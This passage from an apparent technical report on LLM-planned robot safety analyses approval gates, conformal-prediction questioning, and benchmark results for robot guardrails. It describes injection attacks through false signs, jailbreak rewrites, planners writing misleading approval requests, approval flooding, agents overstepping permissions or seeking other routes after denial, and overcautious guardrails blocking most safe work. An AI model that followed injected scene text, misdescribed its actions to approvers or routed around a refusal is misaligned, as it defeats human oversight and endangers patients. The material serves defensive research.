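Now that experiments with signs have been published, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The rule about the defined task comes closest to a legal duty to prevent off-task actions. However, it may not cover the trip to Station 103, because a manufacturer would probably define the robot's task as carrying packages between stations rather than as one particular delivery. The regulation also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so filming a private office doesn't count as one.

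Machine learning can also be part of the safety function, for instance when a neural network detects people in camera images. This could protect people whom a flat laser beam misses, such as someone leaning over a table. But it brings back some of the weakness that the separate hardware was meant to avoid, because an attacker may be able to fool the network by placing something in the scene.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* classifies safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning as high-risk and requires an outside body to assess them. Ordinary presence detectors and safety controllers are on a separate list with its own procedure. A planner that performs no safety function isn't classified as high-risk just because it uses machine learning, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the planner separate from the safety components.

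The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says the term could cover only systems that continue to learn after deployment, or also those that learned during training and no longer change. Most deployed systems are of the second kind. A detector with fixed weights may therefore need an outside assessment only under the broader reading. The risk from a false image is the same whether or not the detector keeps learning, since an attacker can exploit a fixed network too.

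The European Union changed its rules for AI in machinery again in July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An opinion article, Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, objects that this leaves AI safety components without specific legal duties for two years. However, machinery would have faced the same wait under the AI Act, because the amending law also delayed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply to AI in the meantime, although no harmonised standards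 under the machinery regulation yet explain how AI should meet them.

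## Asking a person before off-task or irreversible actions

The notice in the hospital corridor may be true, but the robot's guardrails can't be used to confirm that Station 101 has closed, whereas a nurse at the station could confirm it. If a robot hands such decisions to a person, its designers have to decide when it asks, what the person sees, and what the robot does until the answer arrives.

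### Reasons to ask

A robot may ask a person before acting because its planner is uncertain, because the action departs from the operator's task, or because the action is irreversible. Detecting each of these conditions requires a different component.

| Reason | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The operator says "put the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls | The planner's own probabilities |
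| Deviation | The plan leads to Station 103, and the operator named Station 101 | The signed mission |
| Irreversibility | The robot is about to send a video outside the hospital | A list of actions that nobody can undo |

A robot may need to ask a person before acting because its planner is uncertain, because the action departs from the task, or because the action cannot be undone. A robot that asks for only one of these reasons will miss cases that the others would catch. For example, a planner can be certain about an off-task plan, and an authorised action can be irreversible.

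### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented KnowNo, an early method based on uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, which can also turn uncertain map labels into sets of possible labels, but applies it to the planner's next step:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
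2. The model chooses among the five by letter. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score, f.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person picks from the remaining options or stops the robot if none is right.

The threshold comes from calibration data, a set of N scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. For each scenario, the software calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the model's score for the correct option. Engineers also choose ε, the share of failures they will accept. Then:

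q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉-th smallest error score

Keep option y if f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". With 400 scenarios and an accepted failure rate of 15%, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest error score. If this is 0.75, KnowNo keeps options that score at least 0.25. The scores below are invented.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
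|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Both bowls in the microwave | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For the vague instruction, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. For the precise one, it goes ahead.

If new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration data and the person answers correctly, the robot will choose the right step at least 85% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because a worse model produces larger error scores, which lower the threshold and lead the robot to ask more questions. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence score in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the complete task.

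Ren and colleagues tested the method on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75%, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their total passes a fixed level, without calibration.

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task finished | How often the robot asked |
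|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | No questions | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen | No questions | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clear instructions would ask less. The guarantee does not cover the gap between 87% and 76% in the kitchen, because it assumes that the robot can carry out each chosen step.

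### A hijacked planner can be certain

Suppose the delivery robot's planner reads the false notice and gives Station 103 a score of 0.96 and Station 101 a score of 0.02. Only Station 103 remains as an option, so the robot drives there without asking anyone. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because an attacker chose the scene and the calibration data contained nothing like it.

Adding attacks to the calibration data doesn't solve the problem. If attacks make up 5% of the scenarios, they can fall within the 15% of failures the method accepts, and the threshold may hardly move. If they make up 20% and the correct option scores 0.02 in each, the 341st smallest error score is 0.98 and the threshold drops to 0.02. The robot would then ask about the plastic bowl even after the precise instruction, because three options would remain.

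The planner also writes the options the person chooses from. If it is fully compromised, it can offer four versions of the attacker's plan, and the person would have to notice that the right answer is missing. The planner's uncertainty is still a good reason to ask about vague instructions, but protection against hijacking has to come from triggers that don't use the planner's confidence.

A signed mission provides a trigger for asking a person. Broad permissions are a poor substitute because an agent can do more than it was asked while staying inside its permitted workspace, as software practitioners described in interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The same study reports that agents look for another path after a person denies a request. A refusal should therefore apply to the outcome, such as medicine arriving at Station 103, and not just to one route there.

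### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a procedure for screening software agents' actions based on whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. Fixed rules first block actions that are never acceptable. Other rules then approve low-risk actions automatically, and a person decides on the rest.

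The survey by Liu and colleagues lists collisions, dropped objects and unsafe contact among the robot mistakes that can be irreversible. Many other physical actions fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible. The next table applies the two-part test to invented hospital cases.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Damage if wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along a public corridor | Yes, the robot can turn back | Lost time | Proceed |
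| Leave medicine at the authorised station | Yes, until someone uses it | A missed or wrong dose | Proceed |
| Pour a chemical into a patient's sample | No | A lost sample | Ask |
| Send a video outside the hospital | No | Loss of privacy | Block, or ask if the task requires it |
| Switch off a safety interlock | Yes, by switching it on again | Severe injury in the meantime | Block, or ask several people |

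The last row shows why reversibility is not enough by itself. Anyone can switch an interlock back on, but the injury may already have happened. Reversibility can also depend on time, as in the second row, where staff can retrieve a package from the wrong station only until someone gives the medicine to a patient.

If the robot asks only before irreversible steps, the question can come late. It could drive to Station 103 and ask just before releasing the package. That avoids questions about trips that would have failed anyway, but wastes the journey when the answer is no. The robot should ask about a deviation as soon as it detects one.

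Chepuri and Srivastava propose a numerical risk score for robot actions, based on the type of action, the region, the object, the force, the effect on privacy and the robot's current state. Reversibility isn't a separate factor, though an engineer could add it. The planner can't lower the score by describing an action differently, because trusted software maps each action to a fixed type before scoring it. Chepuri and Srivastava don't test how well the score sorts actions by risk, so a hospital would have to check it against its own incidents and near misses.

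### Wrong answers and approval by habit

Self-driving taxis provide some evidence of how people answer robots' questions in practice, though the published accounts of the incidents below mention neither language models nor attacks.

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt in a crash, according to the preliminary account from the US accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The wrong answer reversed the car's correct decision to stop. As with signs, an answer that removes a restriction should need extra support, such as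 a check by a second person.

The available measurements of how often people approve bad requests come from software agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's original instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file that it had filled with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The tool, recipient and file name all looked normal.

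Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| Request shown | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

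People clearly approved fewer bad actions when the request gave more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows is an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Even with the best request, people approved almost a quarter of the bad actions.

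A real approver could do worse than the volunteers, who knew they were judging requests and worked in sessions of about 20 minutes in which half the requests were bad. If only one request in a thousand is bad, a nurse who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and so has a strong reason to stop reading the requests.

Other evidence suggests this happens with software agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. Some reports involved both. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't measure how often people approve carelessly in ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect fatigue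 or pressure to finish the work.

### Requests that the planner writes

If a hijacked planner writes its own approval request, it can describe the trip to Station 103 as a routine delivery. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much it matters who writes the request, again with software agents. Fifteen current language models acted as approvers and judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when trusted software wrote the request from the action itself.

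In one example, an agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the agent's description and refused the trusted version, which listed both recipients.

The trusted request also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless actions, compared with none before. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages, and the rate would have been 2% without those refusals. The results show how much information the agent's descriptions left out, but because no people took part, they don't show how carefully a nurse would read the full request.

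For a delivery robot, the authorisation gate can write the request because it already holds the mission and the proposed action. A request about the diverted delivery might look like this:

| | Authorised task | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Nurse Station 101 | Nurse Station 103 |
| Package | Medicine package | No change |
| Source of the change | | Text seen by the camera, not verified |
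| Can it be undone? | | Yes, until someone uses the medicine |

The person sees the one changed field beside the original, so they don't have to search a log for it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. The request could include a phone number for Station 101, since calling the nurse there is a better check than looking at a photograph of the notice that misled the planner.

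It is less clear whether the first screen should include the planner's explanation. Removing it barely affected the 15 models' decisions. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent whenever its text is visible, and attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time with the explanation and 5% without it. Some people probably behave like this approver, so leaving the explanation off the first screen is safer.

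Even a request from trusted software will name the wrong station if the map's labels are swapped, and the person will have no reason to object.

The approval must apply only to what the person saw. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, when an approval covered a whole session instead of one exact action, attackers who changed the action afterwards succeeded every time. Chepuri and Srivastava apply the same principle to rooms, so a supervisor's permission to enter one restricted room doesn't cover the others. The approval also expires and records the robot's state, which matters if people enter an empty room after the robot asks but before the answer arrives.

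### Approval by several people

AuthGuard-R requires more approvals as the risk score ρ rises past two limits, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If ρ < τ₁, one person must approve. An example is driving along a public corridor.
- If τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂, two people must approve. Entering a restricted area, for instance, could require an operator and a supervisor.
- If ρ ≥ τ₂, at least t people out of a group of n must approve. This applies to actions such as handling hazardous material or disabling a safety interlock.

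In a 2-of-3 rule, any two of three supervisors can approve an action. Each holds part of a signing key, and the gate accepts the action only if two parts have signed that exact action. An attacker who steals one supervisor's part therefore can't approve anything alone. Chepuri and Srivastava prove this under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the gate blocked the one handwritten attack that tried to get around the rule. They didn't test it with real approvers.

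The proof covers stolen keys but doesn't cover bad judgement by approvers. To estimate roughly how the rule affects mistakes, suppose every approver answers, their errors are independent, and each performs like the volunteers who saw the best request in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 24% | 86% |
| 2 of 2 | 6% | 74% |
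| 2 of 3 | 15% | 95% |
| 3 of 3 | 1% | 63% |

The 2-of-3 rule beats a single approver on both measures, while requiring everyone's agreement blocks many more bad requests but also a lot of legitimate work. In practice, the approvers' errors won't be fully independent, because everyone reads the same request. If it leaves out the changed destination, three people may approve it as readily as one. Each may also assume that someone else has checked it. Calling supervisors separately and having each contact the station by a different route would make their errors more independent.

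More approvers also mean longer waits. Chepuri and Srivastava expect supervisors' response time to exceed the computing time. The delay may be acceptable for hazardous material but would make the rule impractical for ordinary deliveries.

### While the robot waits

If nobody replies, the robot should stay paused, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for software agents. It first needs a safe place to pause, since stopping midway can be dangerous. It can also continue with any steps it would need to take whichever answer it gets. If the routes to Stations 101 and 103 share their first 60 metres, the delivery robot can ask at the pharmacy desk and drive to the junction while it waits.

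Waiting for a person's reply becomes a bigger problem when many robots ask at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and the spike in requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the delayed replies contributed in some cases to congestion on streets already overloaded.

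Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some waiting cars also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo responded in part by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

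Questions from robots can quickly build up into a queue. Suppose one hospital operator takes 30 seconds per question and can therefore answer 120 an hour. Twenty robots that each ask three questions an hour produce 60, which is manageable. If a false notice in a main corridor triples the rate to 180, the queue grows by 60 questions an hour. After an hour, a new question waits 30 minutes, even if the operator answers every question correctly.

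An attacker could deliberately flood the operator with requests, either to stop deliveries or to wear the operator down until one request gets through. Kodathala and colleagues' defence merges identical requests, limits how many can be pending and locks out an agent after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of floods against a simulated approver from 100% to between 45% and 60%, though these figures depend on assumptions about how often the approver overlooks a change. On a robot, a lockout also stops the delivery, so an attacker can stop it by provoking three refusals. The robot should instead lose only its ability to ask for that change and keep its authority to carry out the original mission.

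### Asking less often

The number of questions people receive depends largely on what triggers them. Suppose a robot makes 30 deliveries a day with six steps each. If it asked at 58% of steps, as KnowNo did when sorting food, it would ask about 104 questions a day. At 33 seconds each, the median time for the best request in Hossain and colleagues' study, the questions would take almost an hour. If it asked only when a plan departed from the mission, and this happened on one delivery in 20, it would ask once or twice a day.

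Approving a whole plan in advance also reduces the number of questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as a method that software agents already use. It suits robots whose surroundings rarely change, because every revised plan needs a new approval. The same paper finds that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do. Asking only about risky actions could provide security with fewer interruptions, but the paper found no products that did this.

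If requests are rare, a nurse who sees one a month may have forgotten how to judge it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to reply and how often they reject or edit a request, and planting harmless but wrong requests to see whether they notice. A hospital could plant a request for a trip to the wrong station, with the gate set to block the trip even if staff approve it. If staff approve most of these requests within a couple of seconds, the robot is in practice working without supervision.

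## Measured protection and the cost in completed tasks

A guardrail that rejects every instruction would get a perfect safety score. Tests therefore need hazardous tasks to measure protection and safe tasks to measure how much work the robot still finishes.

### What the benchmarks measure

The tests of AgentSpec and RoboSafe both took their tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator with objects that a robot can open, move, break or switch on. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 750 tasks, of which 450 are hazardous and cover ten kinds of physical hazard. Some hazardous tasks spell out what the robot should do, some are more abstract, and some are long, with a hazard along the way.

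The planner receives the types of objects in the room, the list of skills, an image from the robot's viewpoint and the properties of visible objects. It doesn't receive the contents of closed containers, exact positions or a map of how objects relate to each other, so it has to search.

*SafeAgentBench* reports the share of hazardous tasks that the planner refuses (the rejection rate) and the share in which the harmful result occurs (the risk rate). Harm is judged either from the final state of the objects or by a language model. For long tasks, the benchmark sorts runs into those that finished safely, finished unsafely or didn't finish.

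In the original tests, planners refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions, while the highest risk rate on the detailed tasks was 69%. Much of the gap comes from robots that tried to do something dangerous and failed. *SafeMind* (2025) later ran GPT-4o agents on the same benchmark and found that existing designs still tended to comply with hazardous instructions and differed mainly in whether they succeeded in carrying them out.

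IS-Bench has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right point in the task. A robot that switches the stove off only after a towel has caught fire would fail, even if the final state looks safe. Prompting the planners to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. AGENTSAFE has 8,100 hazardous instructions and scores perception, planning and execution separately. Some models recognised hazards well but refused almost none of the instructions.

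Taheri and colleagues describe ASIMOV as a set of instructions that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, used to measure how often a model agrees with those labels. It tests judgement without requiring a robot to complete a task. RoboJailBench, from 2026, covers attacks on robot planners and defences against them. Wang and colleagues group it with SafeAgentBench as a test of the planner itself, which leaves unclear how much protection a separate guardrail adds.

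### Six guardrails on the same simulated robot

Wang and colleagues tried to answer that question by attaching six guardrails in turn to the same simulated robot. The robot had 17 skills, and they tested it on 300 safe and 300 unsafe instructions from SafeAgentBench. The planners that wrote its action sequences, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, are both old by late-2026 standards.

Five attack methods rewrote the unsafe instructions to get past the planner's own refusals. Three used fixed templates, and two searched automatically for a version that worked. Where the benchmark listed a target state for the objects, a program compared it with their final state in the simulator. For the other tasks, GPT-4o judged whether the robot's actions had achieved the goal.

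Three of the guardrails have not come up before. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, and EMBGuard specialises in hazards for robots. In MADRA, several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is dangerous. The table gives averages over the five attacks, using the text-only versions of the two trained models.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate, GPT-4o | Hazard success rate, GPT-4o | Hazard success rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
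|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.74% | 41.91% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 40.00% | 20.10% | 17.69% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.07% | 19.72% | 17.47% |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22.08% | 13.41% | 24.60% |
| RoboGuard | Whole plan | 82.05% | 23.85% | 23.70% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 31.56% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 15.07% |

Every guardrail reduced harm with both planners, but the size of the reduction sometimes depended on the planner. RoboSafe let through nearly three times as much harm with DeepSeek-V3.2 as with GPT-4o, and MADRA fell from second place to fifth. A site that changes its planner therefore has to test its guardrail again.

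RoboGuard's intervention rate appears too low to explain the fall in the hazard success rate. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 17.95% of attacks, which could have lowered the hazard success rate by at most 17.95 percentage points, but the rate fell by 23.89 points, from 47.74% to 23.85%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it intervened in 7.33% of attacks and the rate fell by 18.21 points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, but replanning is itself an intervention. Their bypass rate may include runs in which RoboGuard rejected a plan and then accepted the replacement, or adding RoboGuard may have changed the planner's output in some other way. The hazard success rate is safer to rely on because it depends on what happened in the simulator.

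An intervention doesn't always prevent harm. Under one of the automated attacks with GPT-4o, RoboSafe failed to intervene in 4.01% of runs, but 4.35% of runs ended in harm, so at least one run ended in harm after RoboSafe intervened.

The next table adds the safe instructions, again with GPT-4o as the planner. Here Llama Guard and EMBGuard check the plan instead of the instruction, with and without the camera image.

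| Guardrail | Hazard success rate | False positive rate | Task completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | 0% | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 34.11% | 11.71% | 57.86% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 31.15% | 19.40% | 50.50% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% |
| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% |

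RoboSafe gave the best protection but left the robot able to complete almost no safe tasks. The effect was less extreme with DeepSeek-V3.2, where RoboSafe blocked 74.92% of safe instructions and the robot completed 20.74% of safe tasks, compared with 61.87% when unguarded. AgentSpec lowered task completion by about one percentage point, or three tasks in the whole set, which could easily be chance. The planner's own mistakes prevented far more tasks from being completed, since the unguarded robot failed at 35% of the safe tasks.

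Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by averaging five measures: bypass rate, hazard success rate, false positive rate, completion rate and delay. With both planners, the version of Llama Guard that reads only the instruction ranks first and RoboSafe ranks last. This order depends on weighting all five equally. Equal weights may suit a robot that tidies toys, but a laboratory where one wrong action could start a fire would have good reason to give the hazard success rate much more weight.

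### Camera images weakened the trained guardrails

In these tests, adding the camera image made both trained guardrails worse at stopping attacks, although it should help them notice hazards that the text doesn't mention, such as a candle beside a curtain. When the guardrails checked the instruction, the image raised Llama Guard's bypass rate from 40.00% to 54.46% and EMBGuard's from 33.07% to 64.07%. The image also raised both guardrails' bypass rates when they checked plans, and again with the other planner.

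Wang and colleagues suggest that the model is biased towards answering "safe" because an ordinary kitchen fills most of the image. False positive rates also fell, which fits this explanation. Part of the loss may therefore come from the model answering "safe" more often in general, which a stricter threshold could correct, though with more false alarms.

This weakens the case for relying on such a model to catch false signs. A text-only guardrail that reads the operator's instruction has no access to the sign. One that receives the image can process the sign, but it also takes in the attacker's text, and it performs worse even when nobody has tampered with the scene.

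### Delay

Fixed rules added almost no time in these tests. AgentSpec's own processing time rounded to 0.00 seconds per task, and the trained models took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. The designs that call general-purpose language models were much slower, with RoboGuard taking 7.59 seconds, MADRA 9.72 and RoboSafe 22.81. RoboSafe's developers had reported an increase of only 0.02 seconds.

With GPT-4o, whole runs of safe tasks took 1.03 times as long with AgentSpec as without a guardrail, 2.67 times with MADRA, 2.77 times with RoboGuard and 4.45 times with RoboSafe. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they took 15.05 times as long with RoboGuard and 20.40 times with RoboSafe. These figures include runs that a guardrail cut short, so they don't show how long a completed task takes. In one case, a trained guardrail made the average run slightly shorter, at 0.96 times the unguarded time.

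The position of the check also affects how soon it can stop an attack. Runs that Llama Guard stopped after reading only the instruction took 2% to 6% as long as the unguarded robot took on the same tasks. Runs it stopped after checking the plan took 30% to 88% as long, because the planner had to finish writing the plan first. Runs that AgentSpec stopped took 51% to 115% as long, and by then the robot had already carried out some of its actions.

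A hospital robot can wait eight seconds before it leaves the pharmacy desk, but the same delay would be dangerous while it is moving or holding something. A robot that stalls or acts late can collide with something or drop its load (*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, 2026). Slow checks should therefore run before the robot starts to move, and only fast ones can run between a command and the motors.

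### The trade-off for 10,000 instructions

Half of the instructions in the comparison were hostile, but a working robot would receive far fewer. Suppose a robot gets 10,000 instructions and 10 of them are hostile. If it behaves as it did in the tests with GPT-4o, the expected number of harms is 10 times the hazard success rate, and the number of safe tasks completed is 9,990 times the task completion rate. For RoboSafe:

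Harms = 10 × 0.0575 ≈ 0.6

Safe tasks completed = 9,990 × 0.1133 ≈ 1,132

The last column divides the safe tasks lost by the harms prevented, both relative to the unguarded robot.

| Guardrail | Expected harms | Safe tasks completed | Safe tasks lost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6,471 | |
| AgentSpec | 3.6 | 6,370 | 83 |
| Llama Guard on the plan, text and image | 3.4 | 5,780 | 506 |
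| EMBGuard on the plan, text and image | 3.1 | 5,045 | 859 |
| Llama Guard on the plan, text only | 2.1 | 5,295 | 443 |
| EMBGuard on the plan, text only | 2.0 | 4,577 | 673 |
| RoboSafe | 0.6 | 1,132 | 1,271 |

EMBGuard with images is a poor choice on these figures, because Llama Guard without images allows fewer harms and more completed tasks. The choice among the others depends on how serious the harm is. Giving up 1,271 deliveries might be justified to prevent one serious fire, but not one broken mug. Even then, a hospital that lost more than four fifths of its deliveries would probably switch the guardrail off.

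Replacing AgentSpec with RoboSafe would prevent about three more harms but reduce the number of completed tasks by 5,238, or roughly 1,760 for each additional harm prevented. The figure for AgentSpec itself is uncertain because it is based on a difference of three tasks in the test.

These ratios depend heavily on the share of hostile instructions. If 1,000 of the 10,000 instructions were hostile, RoboSafe would lose about 11 safe tasks for each harm it prevented, and AgentSpec would lose less than one. A guardrail far too strict for a hospital corridor might suit a public demonstration where visitors compete to make the robot misbehave.

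Because attacks are rare, nearly every intervention is a false alarm. Among the 10,000 instructions, AgentSpec would block about 336 safe ones and intervene in about two hostile ones.

A comparable calculation for the guardrails that read only the instruction uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Text-only Llama Guard would reduce expected harms from 4.2 to 1.8 while completing 5,914 safe tasks instead of 6,181. That is about 110 tasks lost per harm prevented, with a much larger reduction in harm than AgentSpec achieved. This is a good result for attacks that arrive in the instruction, but the guardrail would not detect a false sign. RoboGuard may have a similarly good balance. It blocked only 3.34% of safe instructions with DeepSeek-V3.2 while cutting the hazard success rate by more than two fifths.

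### Why developers report better scores

All three of the action and plan guardrails did better in their developers' own tests. Some of the differences between tests shrink when each result is compared with the unguarded robot's. With AgentSpec, the hazard success rate fell from 47.74% to 35.55% in the independent comparison, and the share of hazardous tasks the robot carried out fell from 84.1% to 66.2% in tests by RoboSafe's developers. These are relative reductions of about 26% and 21%.

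Both figures are well below the perfect score in AgentSpec's own tests, where its developers had written rules to suit the hazards. A hospital that wrote its own rules would have to measure how well they performed.

RoboGuard's results depend more on the tasks. With the same set of harmful behaviours, the attack success rate was 2.3% in its developers' tests and 5.71% in those by Taheri and colleagues. RoboGuard prevented more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in both tests, but only half in the household comparison. General rules about hurting people and blocking exits may not lead a model to write a formula about poisoning or electric shock. RoboGuard also needs a map of the scene, which SafeAgentBench withholds from planners, so the result may depend on which map the testers supplied.

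Studies define success differently too. Taheri and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the harmful outcome appeared in the final plan. The household comparison required the outcome to occur in the simulator, where a robot may fail to carry out a harmful plan because it lacks the skill. Taheri and colleagues also counted fully refusing a partly legitimate instruction as a failure, which explains much of RoboGuard's low score on mixed instructions.

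RoboSafe's effect on safe task completion is the hardest result to explain. RoboSafe prevented nearly as much harm in the comparison (88%) as in its developers' tests (94%). But it lowered safe task completion from 96.2% to 89.0% in the developers' tests and from 64.77% to 11.33% in the comparison. A weaker planner can explain the comparison's lower starting rate, but not why RoboSafe blocked 91% of safe instructions there.

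When a guardrail checks every action, its errors compound over the task. If it wrongly blocks one safe action in five, a ten-action task has only an 11% chance of finishing without a wrongful block, because 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If it wrongly blocks one in a hundred, the chance is 90%. The length of the action sequences and the settings of the model that writes the conditions could therefore change the result greatly. *RoboSafe* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the conditions in its own tests. Until someone runs both set-ups side by side, neither completion rate reliably predicts how RoboSafe would perform on another robot.

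### Attacks through text in the scene

The comparison did not test false signs, which is a large gap. All five attacks changed the instruction, and the attacker could not alter the robot's surroundings.

A guardrail that reads only the instruction would miss a false sign, because "deliver the medicine to Station 101" is a harmless instruction. RoboGuard, AgentSpec and RoboSafe examine the plan or the actions, so they could still catch a dangerous result whatever the source of the attack. But none of them compares the destination with a signed mission, so they could let the robot go to Station 103 instead. The benchmark wouldn't count that trip as a failure, because its unsafe tasks all end in a physical hazard.

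Nagaraja and colleagues measured how such text affects a robot without a guardrail. They did 80 single-robot runs with false text, which they put among the robot's observations in half the runs and in the instruction in the other half. The robot resisted the attack and finished its task in only six runs. When the planner proposed one of the attacker's actions, the simulator almost always carried it out, so the ordinary robot software provided hardly any protection.

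Attacks made through the observations were less successful when they were longer. On average, the robot completed 63% of an attack of two separate actions, but only 15% of one that needed four actions in the right order. An action-level guardrail would therefore mostly have to stop short diversions, which give it few chances to intervene.

The closest tests of a guardrail against this kind of text are the AuthGuard-R trials and the tests of a plan check by Samarakoon and colleagues, but neither involved a robot carrying out its plans. Chang and colleagues used a real robot arm in a few demonstrations, but their defence filters the text before planning and doesn't check the actions.

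A test that filled the gap would run the same robot with false signs, with genuine notices and with no signs, and count its off-task actions, its finished deliveries and the genuine changes it handled correctly. It would also need many different signs, because even if a guardrail stopped 300 out of 300 independent attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Liu and colleagues list a shared method for evaluating robots in a closed loop among the field's open problems.

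### Robots kept stopped by false warnings

A false warning can stop a robot without making it propose any action that a guardrail could block. In one experiment by Nagaraja and colleagues, the robot had to put three kinds of food in a fridge, and false text reported a fault in the fridge. The text was in the observations in five runs and in the instruction in the other five. The robot put away no food in any of the ten runs, compared with an average of 77% of the food without the false text. In nine of the ten runs, it also failed to carry out the request in the false text.

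Even text that nobody intended as an attack can make a planner refuse a legitimate request. In a demonstration by Chang and colleagues, words on a nearby artwork led a GPT-4o planner controlling a real robot arm to raise a safety alert and refuse such a request.

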